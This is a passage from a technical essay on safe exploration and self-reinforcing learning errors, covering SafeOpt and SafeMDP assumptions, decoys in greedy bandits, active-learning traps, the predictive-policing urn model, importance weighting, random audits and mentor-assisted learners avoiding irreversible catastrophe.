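A run without accidents can also be misleading as evidence for *L* = 1. Between neighbouring queries in the table, the value falls at rates of 0.25, 0.67 and 1, never faster. But the system chose those queries by assuming *L* = 1, and it never sampled past 1.6, where the value may drop sharply. If the true rate is 2, the value could also dip to −0.1 at *x* = 0.45, between two safe readings. That point is certified as safe, yet SafeOpt may never test it, because it tests only points that might enlarge the certified set or turn out to be the best.

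### Places with no way back

SafeOpt can switch directly from any option to any other, but a rover has to drive to each place it tests. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the proof to this kind of problem. A *Markov decision process* is a set of states, with actions that move the system from one state to another. In the paper's version, the result of each action is fixed and known in advance, but which states are safe is unknown.

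Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if the state passes the same test with *L* as before, the system can reach it from states it has already accepted, and there is a safe route back. Without the last condition, a rover could drive into a crater with a safe floor and never get out. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the system visits no unsafe state and, in finite time, identifies every state it can safely reach and return from, up to the accuracy *ε*.

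Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using terrain data from a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars. Slopes above 30 degrees could damage the rover, so they set the limit at 25 degrees. SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored whether the rover could return got stuck quickly.

The theorem does not cover this test, because the researchers fixed *β* at 2 to make the rover less cautious. They also had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and good exploration. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a rover on unmapped ground would need another source for its settings.

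### Where the two bounds come from

To estimate *L* from data, an engineer has to measure the function at several points, and in a dangerous setting those points must already be safe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore rule out the usual estimation methods for problems where no accident is acceptable. The steepest slope among the measurements also gives only a lower bound on *L*.

One response is to drop *L* and certify an option whenever its own lower bound is above the threshold. Sui and colleagues mention this variant, and it became popular in robotics. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also works directly from the Gaussian process, and criticises earlier methods because their smoothness assumptions add another critical setting. But the error bars are valid only if *B* is, so the whole guarantee then depends on *B*.

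The norm bound *B* is harder to justify than *L*. An engineer may know from physics how fast a temperature can change, but hardly anyone has an intuition for a function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive a numerical upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. Choosing an enormous value does not solve the problem, because it is hard to tell what would count as enormous, and the error bars may become so wide that exploration never starts.

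Computing the norm from data gives only a lower bound, because many functions pass through any finite set of readings and the standard calculation finds the one with the smallest norm. For the four readings in the table, with the same kernel as before, the calculation gives about 1.3. If the true function drops to −0.8 at *x* = 2, which a true rate of 2 allows, its norm must be at least 5.1. The system would need a reading at *x* = 2 to discover that 1.3 was far too low, but its own rule prevents it from sampling there.

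### Attempts to replace the assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It certifies *x*′ from a reading *y* at *x* if

*y* − *E* − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

where *E* is the largest error that a reading can contain. The proof takes one line. The true value at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and it cannot fall by more than *L* × distance on the way to *x*′. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified option to try next, so a poor model can waste queries but cannot cause an accident.

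This seems to me the most useful of the replacements, because it stops the model from using the same beliefs to choose its data and to certify the next trial as safe.

The proof that SafeOpt explores everything reachable does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in some contrived cases, though this did not happen in their experiments. The method also depends completely on *L*. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper by Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), suggests getting *L* from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Either could serve as an outside check, provided the simulation was not fitted only to data from the region already certified.

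Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm instead of avoiding it. They compute the smallest norm consistent with the readings on finer and finer grids. This value rises toward the true norm, and for sufficiently smooth functions theory describes how quickly the gap closes, so they can fit a curve and estimate the limit. On test functions with known norms, the estimates were very close. A second version aims for an upper bound and succeeded in every case but one, where it gave 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880.

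The method needs noise-free readings on a dense grid, and every reading must be safe to take. This suits an engineer replacing a slow control program with a fast approximation, because running the program on a computer harms nobody. For a robot on an unfamiliar floor, the method assumes the safe access that the norm was supposed to help provide. Wenzel and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithms are partly heuristic, since the theory describes ever finer grids and any real grid is finite.

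*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) bounds measurement noise using the *scenario approach*, which derives a bound from random simulated cases. The usual proofs assume that very large errors are extremely rare, which is false of some radar and lidar sensors. This method instead draws many simulated errors and takes the largest as the bound. For one measured quantity at one step, 688 draws are enough for 99.9 percent confidence that the bound covers at least 99 percent of errors. The user must be able to simulate the noise correctly and must still know the function's norm, which here also gives the limit on its rate of change.

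*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and simulates whole functions. The method draws functions at random from a distribution the user chooses, adjusts each one to fit the readings, and uses the highest and lowest values at each point as the ends of the error bar. It needs neither *L* nor the norm bound, and it can handle functions with sudden jumps. In a test on a real pendulum, it tuned the controller without a safety violation.

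The guarantee now requires the true function to behave like one more draw from the user's distribution. If functions in that distribution have no cliffs, none of the simulated functions will have one, and safe readings from flat ground will not add any. The user can at least judge whether the simulated functions look realistic, which is much harder to do with a norm.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the seed is a cautious *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, which may come from a simulator or old data. While a new policy explores, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the cautious policy took over. When the total reaches a set budget, the cautious policy takes control. Safety here means keeping the expected total harm within the budget, which is a weaker promise than avoiding every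 unsafe step. The proof still assumes known Lipschitz constants, a known norm bound, and a cautious policy that is safe under every model of the world the system treats as plausible.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) address a difficulty with computing the worst case over all those plausible models by drawing a finite number of models and requiring the policy to be safe in each. *B* determines how many models the proof requires. In a simple case with one state variable, a failure probability of 0.01, and the formula's precision term set to 1, it requires 91 models when *B* = 2 and about 37,000 when *B* = 4. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

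| Approach | What it no longer needs | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-only bounds | The norm bound and a suitable kernel | *L* and a firm limit on the noise |
| Norm estimation | A guess at the norm | Extra smoothness, and safe noise-free readings on a dense grid |
| Simulated noise | The assumption that large errors are extremely rare | A correct noise simulator and the norm bound |
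| Simulated functions | *L* and the norm bound | The distribution that the user chose |
| Safe policy prior | A seed made up of individual safe options | A safe fallback policy, Lipschitz constants and the norm bound |
| Sampled models | A search for the worst plausible model | Enough samples, the norm bound and a policy that is safe with room to spare |

Vignola and colleagues say that safe exploration is generally "ill-posed" without prior knowledge. That knowledge might come from physics, a simulator, old records or a mentor whom the system can ask. A simulator helps only if someone can say how far it may differ from reality.

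## Proofs that a learner can stay wrong for ever

SafeOpt finds everything within its reach because it tests options it is unsure about. A *greedy* learner always takes the option that currently looks best. It can settle on the wrong option for ever, even if its readings are accurate on average and it always uses the explanation that fits them best. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this can happen.

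They study *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and gets a noisy reading of that option's value. Their learner has a list of possible worlds, each giving a value to every option, and the list includes the true world. The learner starts with a few warm-up readings that someone else chose. In each later round, it finds the world that best fits all its readings (by least squares) and takes the best option in that world.

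### Decoys

Suppose option A is worth 0.5 and option B is worth 0.8. The learner considers only two possible worlds, this one and another in which A is still worth 0.5 but B is worth only 0.3. If it comes to believe in the other world, it will choose A every time. Readings of A average 0.5 in both worlds, so the learner cannot tell the worlds apart this way, however many readings it takes. A reading of B could distinguish them, but the learner has no reason to take one because it believes B is worth less than A.

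Slivkins and colleagues call the false world a *decoy*. A decoy's best option is inferior in the real world but has the same value in both worlds. A problem is *self-identifiable* if it has no decoys, which means that knowing the true value of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior.

Now suppose the learner knows that the two values sum to 1.3. This rules out the decoy, whose values sum to 0.8. The learner can still start with wrong estimates, such as 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. It will then choose A, but the readings will average 0.5. Once its estimate for A falls below 0.65, its estimate for B will be higher, and it will switch. The learner is as greedy as before, but it can now use its readings of A to estimate B as well.

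### Both halves of the theorem

The theorem is about *regret*, the total value a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. A learner stuck on A loses 0.3 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For a finite list of worlds and a finite set of options, Slivkins and colleagues prove that:

- If the problem is self-identifiable, a greedy learner's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the warm-up readings were.
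- If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one reading of each option, there is some probability above zero that it will choose the decoy's best option in every later round.

To prove the positive half, suppose the learner keeps choosing an inferior option. The average reading for that option approaches its true value. Eventually, any world that gives the option a different value fits the data worse than the true world, so the best-fitting world must give the option its true value. But in a self-identifiable problem, the option is inferior in every world that gives it that value, so the learner stops choosing it.

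The negative half relies on two unlucky events. The warm-up readings of all the other options must be close to their values in the decoy, and the running average for the decoy's best option must stay close to its true value from then on. The decoy is then the best-fitting world after the warm-up, and it remains so because the learner gathers no more data on the other options. The two events involve different readings, so they are independent, and since each has a probability above zero, so does the chance of both occurring.

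In the example with A and B, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner starts with one reading of each option. In 40 percent of runs, the reading of B is below 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, so the learner chooses A from the start and never switches. Otherwise it begins with B, but a few low readings can still pull the average below 0.55, after which it never chooses B again. In total, about 69 percent of runs get stuck. If the standard deviation is 0.1, only about 0.6 percent do. Both cases count as failures under the theorem, which establishes only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero.

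When greedy learners succeed, the main reason is the structure of the problem rather than the greedy rule. Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, regret grows slowly for any learner, greedy or not, that stops choosing an option once the data have shown it to be inferior.

### How common decoys are

Decoys are common in several standard kinds of bandit problem. In a *linear* bandit, an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner must estimate the weights. Suppose each option sets two switches, with +1 for on and −1 for off, and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The best option has both switches on and is worth 0.8. Turning the second switch off reduces the value to 0.4. If the weights were instead 0.2 and −0.2, that option would also be worth 0.4 and would be the best available. A learner with these false estimates will keep choosing it and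 getting the 0.4 it predicts.

Slivkins and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that almost every linear bandit has a decoy. They prove the same for *Lipschitz* bandits, in which the learner knows only a limit on how fast the value can change, like the one SafeOpt used to certify nearby options. To build a decoy, they take an inferior option, keep its true value, and make the values of all other options fall away from it as steeply as the limit allows. The limit doesn't protect a greedy learner, because the value could still rise or fall where the learner has not tried. These results apply to versions of the problems with values rounded to a grid. They also prove a similar but less complete theorem for infinite lists of worlds.

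A greedy learner can correct its errors if the cases it sees vary. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees a description of each case before choosing, as a doctor sees a patient's records before choosing a treatment. If values are linear in the features, and the features of every option vary enough from case to case, the learner eventually learns all the weights from the results of its own choices. The variation can be very small, as long as it covers every feature.

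Variety in the cases does not help if some weight affects only one option. Suppose a weight affects the benefit of a new treatment but of no other. A learner that wrongly believes the weight is negative may never choose the new treatment, and no variety among the patients who get other treatments will correct the mistake. Such a false belief is a decoy, and Lipschitz contextual bandits almost always have decoys too. Slivkins and colleagues suggest that a greedy learner needs both varied cases and a formula that lets it apply what it learns from some cases to distant ones.

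### Four groups on a line

Active learners can fall into this trap even though they request labels for the cases they are least certain about, which is supposed to prevent it. Dasgupta gives an example in which the usual method settles on the wrong answer. The data lie in four groups along a line, and the learner has to choose a boundary, labelling everything to the left of it negative and everything to the right positive. No boundary labels every point correctly.

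| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True labels | Errors with the boundary in the middle of group 3 | Errors with the boundary between groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner begins with labels for a few random points, which may well all come from the two large outer groups. If so, it places its first boundary about halfway between those groups, inside group 3. It then queries the point nearest the boundary, also in group 3, and adjusts the boundary slightly. Every later query lands in group 3 as well, and the boundary settles in the middle of it. Group 2 is far enough from the boundary that the learner classifies all its points as negative with high confidence, so it never queries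 them. With an unlimited supply of data, there is always another point in group 3 to query, so even infinitely many labels leave the error at 5 percent.

The extra labels keep adding to the evidence for the worse boundary, the one in group 3. It classifies all the labelled points correctly, while the better boundary gets about half of the queries in group 3 wrong. With a decoy, by contrast, the readings fit the false world and the true one equally well.

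*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) explains a related example as a *local minimum*, a place where any small change makes the error larger. The boundary here is also at a local minimum. If it moves left from the middle of group 3, the true error rises from 5 percent to 7.5 percent before falling to 2.5 percent, so a learner that makes only small adjustments won't reach the lower error.

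The initial random labels give some protection. The chance that they all come from the outer groups is 35 percent with ten labels and 0.5 percent with fifty. But detecting a smaller hidden group would require a larger sample, and Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse when the data have many features, since there are more places where such a group could be missed.

One remedy is to change how confidence is defined. Dasgupta describes a learner that keeps every boundary the labels have not yet ruled out, instead of only the best one, and queries any point that these boundaries classify differently. After the same unlucky start, all the boundaries between the outer groups are still possible, and they classify group 2 differently, so the learner queries it. Importance weighting is another remedy because it gives every point some chance of being queried.

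Asking about uncertain cases can still work well. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* also cites the original 1994 work on the method, in which a classifier trained on 999 selected examples beat one trained on all 319,463 in six of ten categories. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that one version of the method reaches the best linear classifier.

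### The hot stove effect as a theorem

In the earlier example from Denrell, the learner takes two readings of an option whose true value is zero. It then takes ten more if their average is positive, but one more if it is negative. To find the overall bias, suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of the first two is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its mean distance from zero is about 0.56 in either case.

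After a good start, the first two readings are 2 of 12, so the expected final average is 0.56 × 2/12, or about 0.09. After a bad start they are 2 of 3, and the expected final average is about −0.38. The mean of the two is −0.14. Denrell calculates that 58.7 percent of learners end up with an average below the true value. If the readings are five times as noisy, the bias is five times as large.

The general proof works in the same way. If the learner starts with *k* readings and then takes *n* more, the final average gives the first batch a weight of *k*/(*k* + *n*). The later readings are correct on average, so only the first batch can introduce a bias:

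expected final average = true value + covariance(first average, *k*/(*k* + *n*))

When a better start leads to more sampling, a higher first average gets a lower weight, so the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low on average. The formula also explains why the bias is upward when a bad start leads to more sampling, and it holds for any distribution of readings with a mean and a variance. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result and apply it to clinical trials that assign more patients to treatments with promising early results. The average results in such a trial would underestimate the effect of every treatment.

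Denrell shows that most Bayesian learners also end up with an estimate that is too low, even though they take account of how few readings they have. Their beliefs are still correct on average across all the values an option might have. In a simulation with the same sampling rule, noise with a variance of 5, and true values equally likely to be positive or negative, 57.7 percent of the learners finished with a negative estimate. The optimistic minority balanced the average because they had more data and held more extreme beliefs.

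More data can correct this bias, but not the errors caused by a decoy or a badly placed boundary, where the learner's wrong belief agrees with everything it will go on to see. Denrell's learner still gets readings, and its bias disappears if it takes enough of them. The error becomes permanent only if the learner drops the option altogether. In the numerical case, a learner that stopped after a bad start would keep its average of about −0.56, because it would get no further readings to contradict it. The same thing happens to the greedy learner that gives up on option B.

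### How likely permanent failure is

The theorem of Slivkins and colleagues guarantees only that the probability of failure is above zero, and they acknowledge that it may be very small. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives more informative figures for a simpler problem. Its learner has two options, each of which succeeds or fails on each trial, and results for one option give no information about the other.

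A greedy learner can fail permanently if the better option fails in all of its warm-up trials, because the learner then never chooses it again. This is extremely unlikely with many warm-up trials, but Banihashem and colleagues show that less extreme bad luck is also enough. If each option has *N* warm-up trials and the two success rates differ by less than about 1/√*N*, the probability of permanent failure is at least a constant times 1/√*N*. For options that are close enough together, a hundred times as many warm-up trials therefore reduces this lower bound only tenfold. For options that are further apart, the lower bound falls much faster, roughly exponentially in *N* times the square of the difference.

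A more pessimistic learner, which ranks options by the lower ends of their error bars, does no better. When the options are close together, its chance of permanent failure has a similar minimum. Optimism, which means ranking by the upper ends, helps because an option with few trials has a wide error bar and so gets a high score. However, a fixed amount of optimism still leaves some chance of permanent failure.

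Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, argue that the remaining chance of getting stuck is often worth accepting. Their learner is greedy, but in its simplest form it adds a few imaginary successes to each option's record, so it takes more failures to give up on an option. The chance of getting stuck falls exponentially with the number of imaginary successes. For success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, their approximation gives about 1.2 percent with one imaginary success and 0.03 percent with two. Over 5,000 rounds, adding the second reduces the expected loss from getting stuck from about 18 successes to 0.4, while their estimate of the loss from extra trials rises only from 1 to 2. In their simulations, greedy learners with well-chosen settings matched or beat leading methods that explore deliberately.

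Zhou and colleagues point out that average regret in these simulations can look flat after a while, although it is still growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The growth comes from the few runs that got stuck and is too slow to see. An organisation running thousands of short experiments may reasonably care only about the average. Someone who relies on a single system for years also needs to know whether that system is stuck, which its own readings may never show.

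## Calculations of how much outside data is enough

Data that a stuck learner did not choose can correct it, and researchers have calculated how much is needed for a few simple models. One of these models, from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), describes software that sends police officers wherever past records show the most crime. The officers record the crime they find there, and those records determine where they patrol next.

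### An urn with two colours

The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area it stands for, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer visits A next.

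Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in area A and 11 percent in area B. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so A would get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6 percent. Not everyone would accept that as the aim of policing, but it defines a correct allocation to compare the model's against.

If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, new balls arrive in the correct ratio of 10 red to 11 black, which tilts the urn towards B and sends more visits there. Once the urn holds 10 red balls for every 11 black ones, new balls arrive in the ratio of 10 × 10 to 11 × 11, or 100 to 121. Whatever the mixture, the odds that a new ball is black are 1.1 times the odds already in the urn, so the mixture keeps shifting towards B. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share of patrols falls to zero with probability 1. The officer records only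 real crimes, but the error comes from counting them without allowing for the number of visits made to each area.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn doesn't drift toward either colour, and each colour's share settles at a level that depends largely on the early random draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

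The theorem does not give the speed of the drift, which is extremely slow when the rates are as close as 10 and 11 percent. On average, by the time the red balls have doubled ten times, the black balls have doubled eleven times. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would need about 300,000 more finds, or roughly 8,000 years at one patrol a day, before B got twice as many patrols as A.

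The drift is faster when the rates differ more and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1 percent chance of expiring every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier district's share of patrols climbed towards 100 percent, although the correct share was 56.7 percent.

### Adding residents' reports

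Residents also report crimes, and their reports come in from both areas whichever one the officer visits. Suppose these reports carry a weight *w*, the officer's finds carry the remaining 1 − *w*, and the reports match the true crime rates. If a share *x* of patrols goes to A, the average daily additions to the urn are:

for A: (1 − *w*) × 0.10 × *x* + *w* × 0.10

for B: (1 − *w*) × 0.11 × (1 − *x*) + *w* × 0.11

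The urn settles when A's share of the new balls equals *x*, its share of the balls already there. This gives a quadratic equation, whose solution Ensign and colleagues write as:

*x* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √(((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *sκ*)

Here *s* is the correct share, 10/21, and *κ* measures how strong the outside data are compared with the feedback. It equals [*w* × (0.10 + 0.11)] / [(1 − *w*) × (0.11 − 0.10)]. When reports carry 10 percent of the weight, *κ* is 0.021/0.009, or 2.33, and A gets 37.6 percent of the patrols.

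| Weight of residents' reports | A's share with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent | A's share with crime rates of 10 and 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 100%, which gives the correct share | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Even a few reports prevent the total collapse, and when the areas are similar, giving reports a modest weight removes most of the error. When B has twice as much crime as A, the same 10 percent weight leaves A with about a quarter of the patrols it should have. How much outside data is enough therefore depends on the difference between the areas' crime rates, which the software is supposed to find out. Ensign and colleagues point out that feedback does little harm when areas have similar crime rates, but that predictive policing is useful only when the rates differ.

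All these figures depend on the assumption that residents report crime equally well everywhere. If people in A report only half as large a fraction of crimes as people in B, then with equal weights and crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, A's share settles at about 30 percent instead of 46. Giving the reports all the weight would raise it only to 31 percent. The reports are an outside check on where the officer looks, but they add their own error. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and they warn that their remedies might fail if the assumption of equal reporting doesn't hold.

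### Undoing the selection

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no outside data. When an officer finds a crime in one area, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose A gets 90 of every 100 patrols and B gets 10. The patrols find about 9 crimes in A and 1.1 in B. The software keeps 10 percent of the records from A and 90 percent of those from B, leaving about 0.9 and 0.99, the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

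Residents' reports do not need this filter, because they do not depend on where the officer went. If the software also uses these reports, it gives extra weight to those from the area without a patrol, to make up for the missing finds there.

In simulations, the corrected urn settled close to the right shares. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using. Without the filter, PredPol's predictions varied wildly between simulated years and did not settle at the correct rates. With the filter, they still fluctuated considerably, but around the correct rates.

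The correction still needs every area to keep getting some visits. The simulation chose each day's area by a weighted coin toss, so both areas kept getting them. But according to the paper, PredPol's users send officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime, which can leave other areas with no patrols.

### The price of a small chance

Dropping records is wasteful when each one is expensive. Importance weighting keeps them all, with weights of 1/*p*. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove how well this works for a learner choosing among a finite list of *H* classifiers. Suppose the learner sees *T* cases and asks for each label with a probability of at least *p*<sub>min</sub>. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds for every classifier on the list at once:

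|estimated error − true error| ≤ (√2 ÷ *p*<sub>min</sub>) × √((ln *H* + ln(2/*δ*)) ÷ *T*)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, so the learner ends up with the best classifier on the list. This property, called *consistency*, holds no matter how badly the learner's current beliefs direct the rest of its queries. In Dasgupta's four-group example, a minimum probability of 2 percent would produce a label from the neglected group about once in every 1,000 cases.

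The price is variance. At a probability of 0.02, each label has a weight of 50, so one extra error among the checked cases adds 50 to the estimate. Suppose a classifier is confident about 10,000 cases and wrong about 100 of them:

| Chance of checking each case | Weight | Labels needed, on average | Estimated number of errors | Chance of finding no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 200 | 100 ± 70 | 13% |
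| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 ± 30 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5,000 | 100 ± 10 | Practically zero |

The ranges are one standard deviation either way. In the worst case the theorem allows, the learner could need 2/*p*<sub>min</sub>² times as many labels as one that labels everything, or 5,000 times as many when *p*<sub>min</sub> is 0.02. The actual number should be far lower, but when the chance of checking is very small, the benefit can take a long time to appear.

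Beygelzimer and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by setting *p*, the chance of requesting a label, according to how much the remaining classifiers disagree about a case. Their rule needs no minimum probability and still comes close to the best classifier on the list. But *p* is zero when all the remaining classifiers agree, so if they all make the same mistake on some kind of case, the learner never collects the labels that would reveal it. This doesn't affect the choice between them, because they share the mistake, but it makes the winner's estimated error too low. Certifying an error rate therefore still requires coverage.

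The first guarantee also weakens for any learner as the list of classifiers gets longer. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) take a different approach that covers active learning with importance weights. They imagine that each round has a pair of observations and the learner sees only one. They then measure how much the learner's later performance on the pair reveals about which one it saw. The less it reveals, the closer the learner's performance on its own data must be to its performance on new data.

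### Three hundred random cases

Someone who only wants to know how often a finished system fails can check a random sample of its cases. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So if 300 random cases produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent.

If a sample contains no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 cases. One failure among 300 cases raises the limit from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Population size hardly matters, so 300 cases are as informative about a population of ten million as about one of a hundred thousand. The cases must come from the conditions in which the system will work, and if developers later retrain the system, the cases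 provide little evidence about the new version. Tax authorities similarly use random audits to find what their targeted audits miss.

The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction *c* of them, 300 passes show only that *c* times the failure rate is below 1 percent. The upper limit on the true failure rate is therefore 2 percent if the grader detects half of all failures and 10 percent if it detects a tenth, and there is no limit if it detects none.

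A larger sample can make up for a weak grader only if someone knows *c*. Twice as many cases are enough when *c* is one half, but estimating *c* requires cases already known to be failures. A random sample of 300 cases from a system that fails 1 percent of the time contains only about three failures, so correcting a judge model with human labels is expensive when failures are rare.

### When a trial cannot be undone

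Checking old answers at random harms nobody, but if an action destroys a machine 1 percent of the time, 300 trials will destroy about three machines.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why trial and error fails here. A learner has two actions. One always earns a reward, and the other leads to a state with no rewards and no way out. If the learner does not know which is which, no method can guarantee a good result, because the learner can find out only by trying one of them, and that one may be the action it cannot undo.

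Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a broader result about learners that explore enough to guarantee that they eventually act optimally in any computable environment. With probability 1, every possible event eventually either happens to such a learner or becomes permanently inaccessible, unless the true environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever. One such event is the learner's own destruction. If that becomes inaccessible, they count the learner as incapacitated, since any capable machine in the real world could find a way to destroy itself. The guarantee of optimality still holds after a disaster, because nothing could do better than the learner from inside an inescapable trap.

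A learner with an adviser can find out what to do in a dangerous situation without trying the alternatives. Kosoy's learner has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and adviser. It takes an action only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the learner has not yet discarded. Otherwise it lets the adviser act. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action in every situation. The learner can then do much better than an adviser who usually chooses badly but safely. The number of times the learner hands over control grows roughly as the fourth root of how far ahead it plans, so planning 10,000 times as far ahead requires about ten times as many handovers.

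*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption that the list of possible worlds is finite. Its learner ranks the possible worlds by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches a threshold *β*, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those worlds. It tends to ask the mentor for help when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than that plan. In the long run, the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

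They also prove a safety result about any event that has not happened before, provided that the learner's list includes worlds complex enough to represent it. The probability that the learner ever causes the event for the first time is at most:

(1 − *β*) ÷ (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the probability that the learner gave the true world at the start. The proof uses a second world that is identical to the true one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards, and *c* is its starting probability divided by *w*. Until the event happens, the two worlds predict the same data, so no observation can make the second less likely relative to the first. If *β* is high enough, the learner always takes the second world into account and avoids the event. Like a decoy, this world is never ruled out because the learner never gathers the data that would refute it, but here that keeps the learner safe.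 The same caution makes the learner avoid harmless new things until the mentor has tried them.

The mentor must avoid causing the catastrophe but does not need to describe it or even recognise it. The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* and *c* are both 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 percent takes a *β* of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter do not say how quickly the requests for help become rare, and nobody could compute the learner's beliefs in general.

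*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates. Its learner never sees how risky its actions were, and learns only from what a mentor would do in the cases it asks about. The paper assumes that the mentor's answer in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, and that a constant like SafeOpt's *L* limits how fast the extra risk grows with the distance between cases.

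That assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the cases lie on a line with 10,000 sections, each with its own right answer, and the learner faces a million cases but asks the mentor only 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Even if each wrong answer carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, the learner's chance of surviving all million cases is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner that asks about a share of cases that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

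The results are much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples and the learner knows what kind of pattern to look for. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor about a few cases at random, and also asks whenever a case is too far from every earlier one where the mentor gave the predicted answer. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the harm from each mistake. As the number of cases grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of cases that need a question.

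A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends this from safety to reward. The learner's average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, even though some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. The mentor only has to show what they would do in the current situation, but the learner copies any recklessness in those answers.

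The number of questions depends heavily on how many features it takes to describe a situation. With *n* features, the bound on the share of steps that need a question falls as *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
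| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A real robot or medical system would have far more than ten features. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the learner would not have to ask about every kind of situation.

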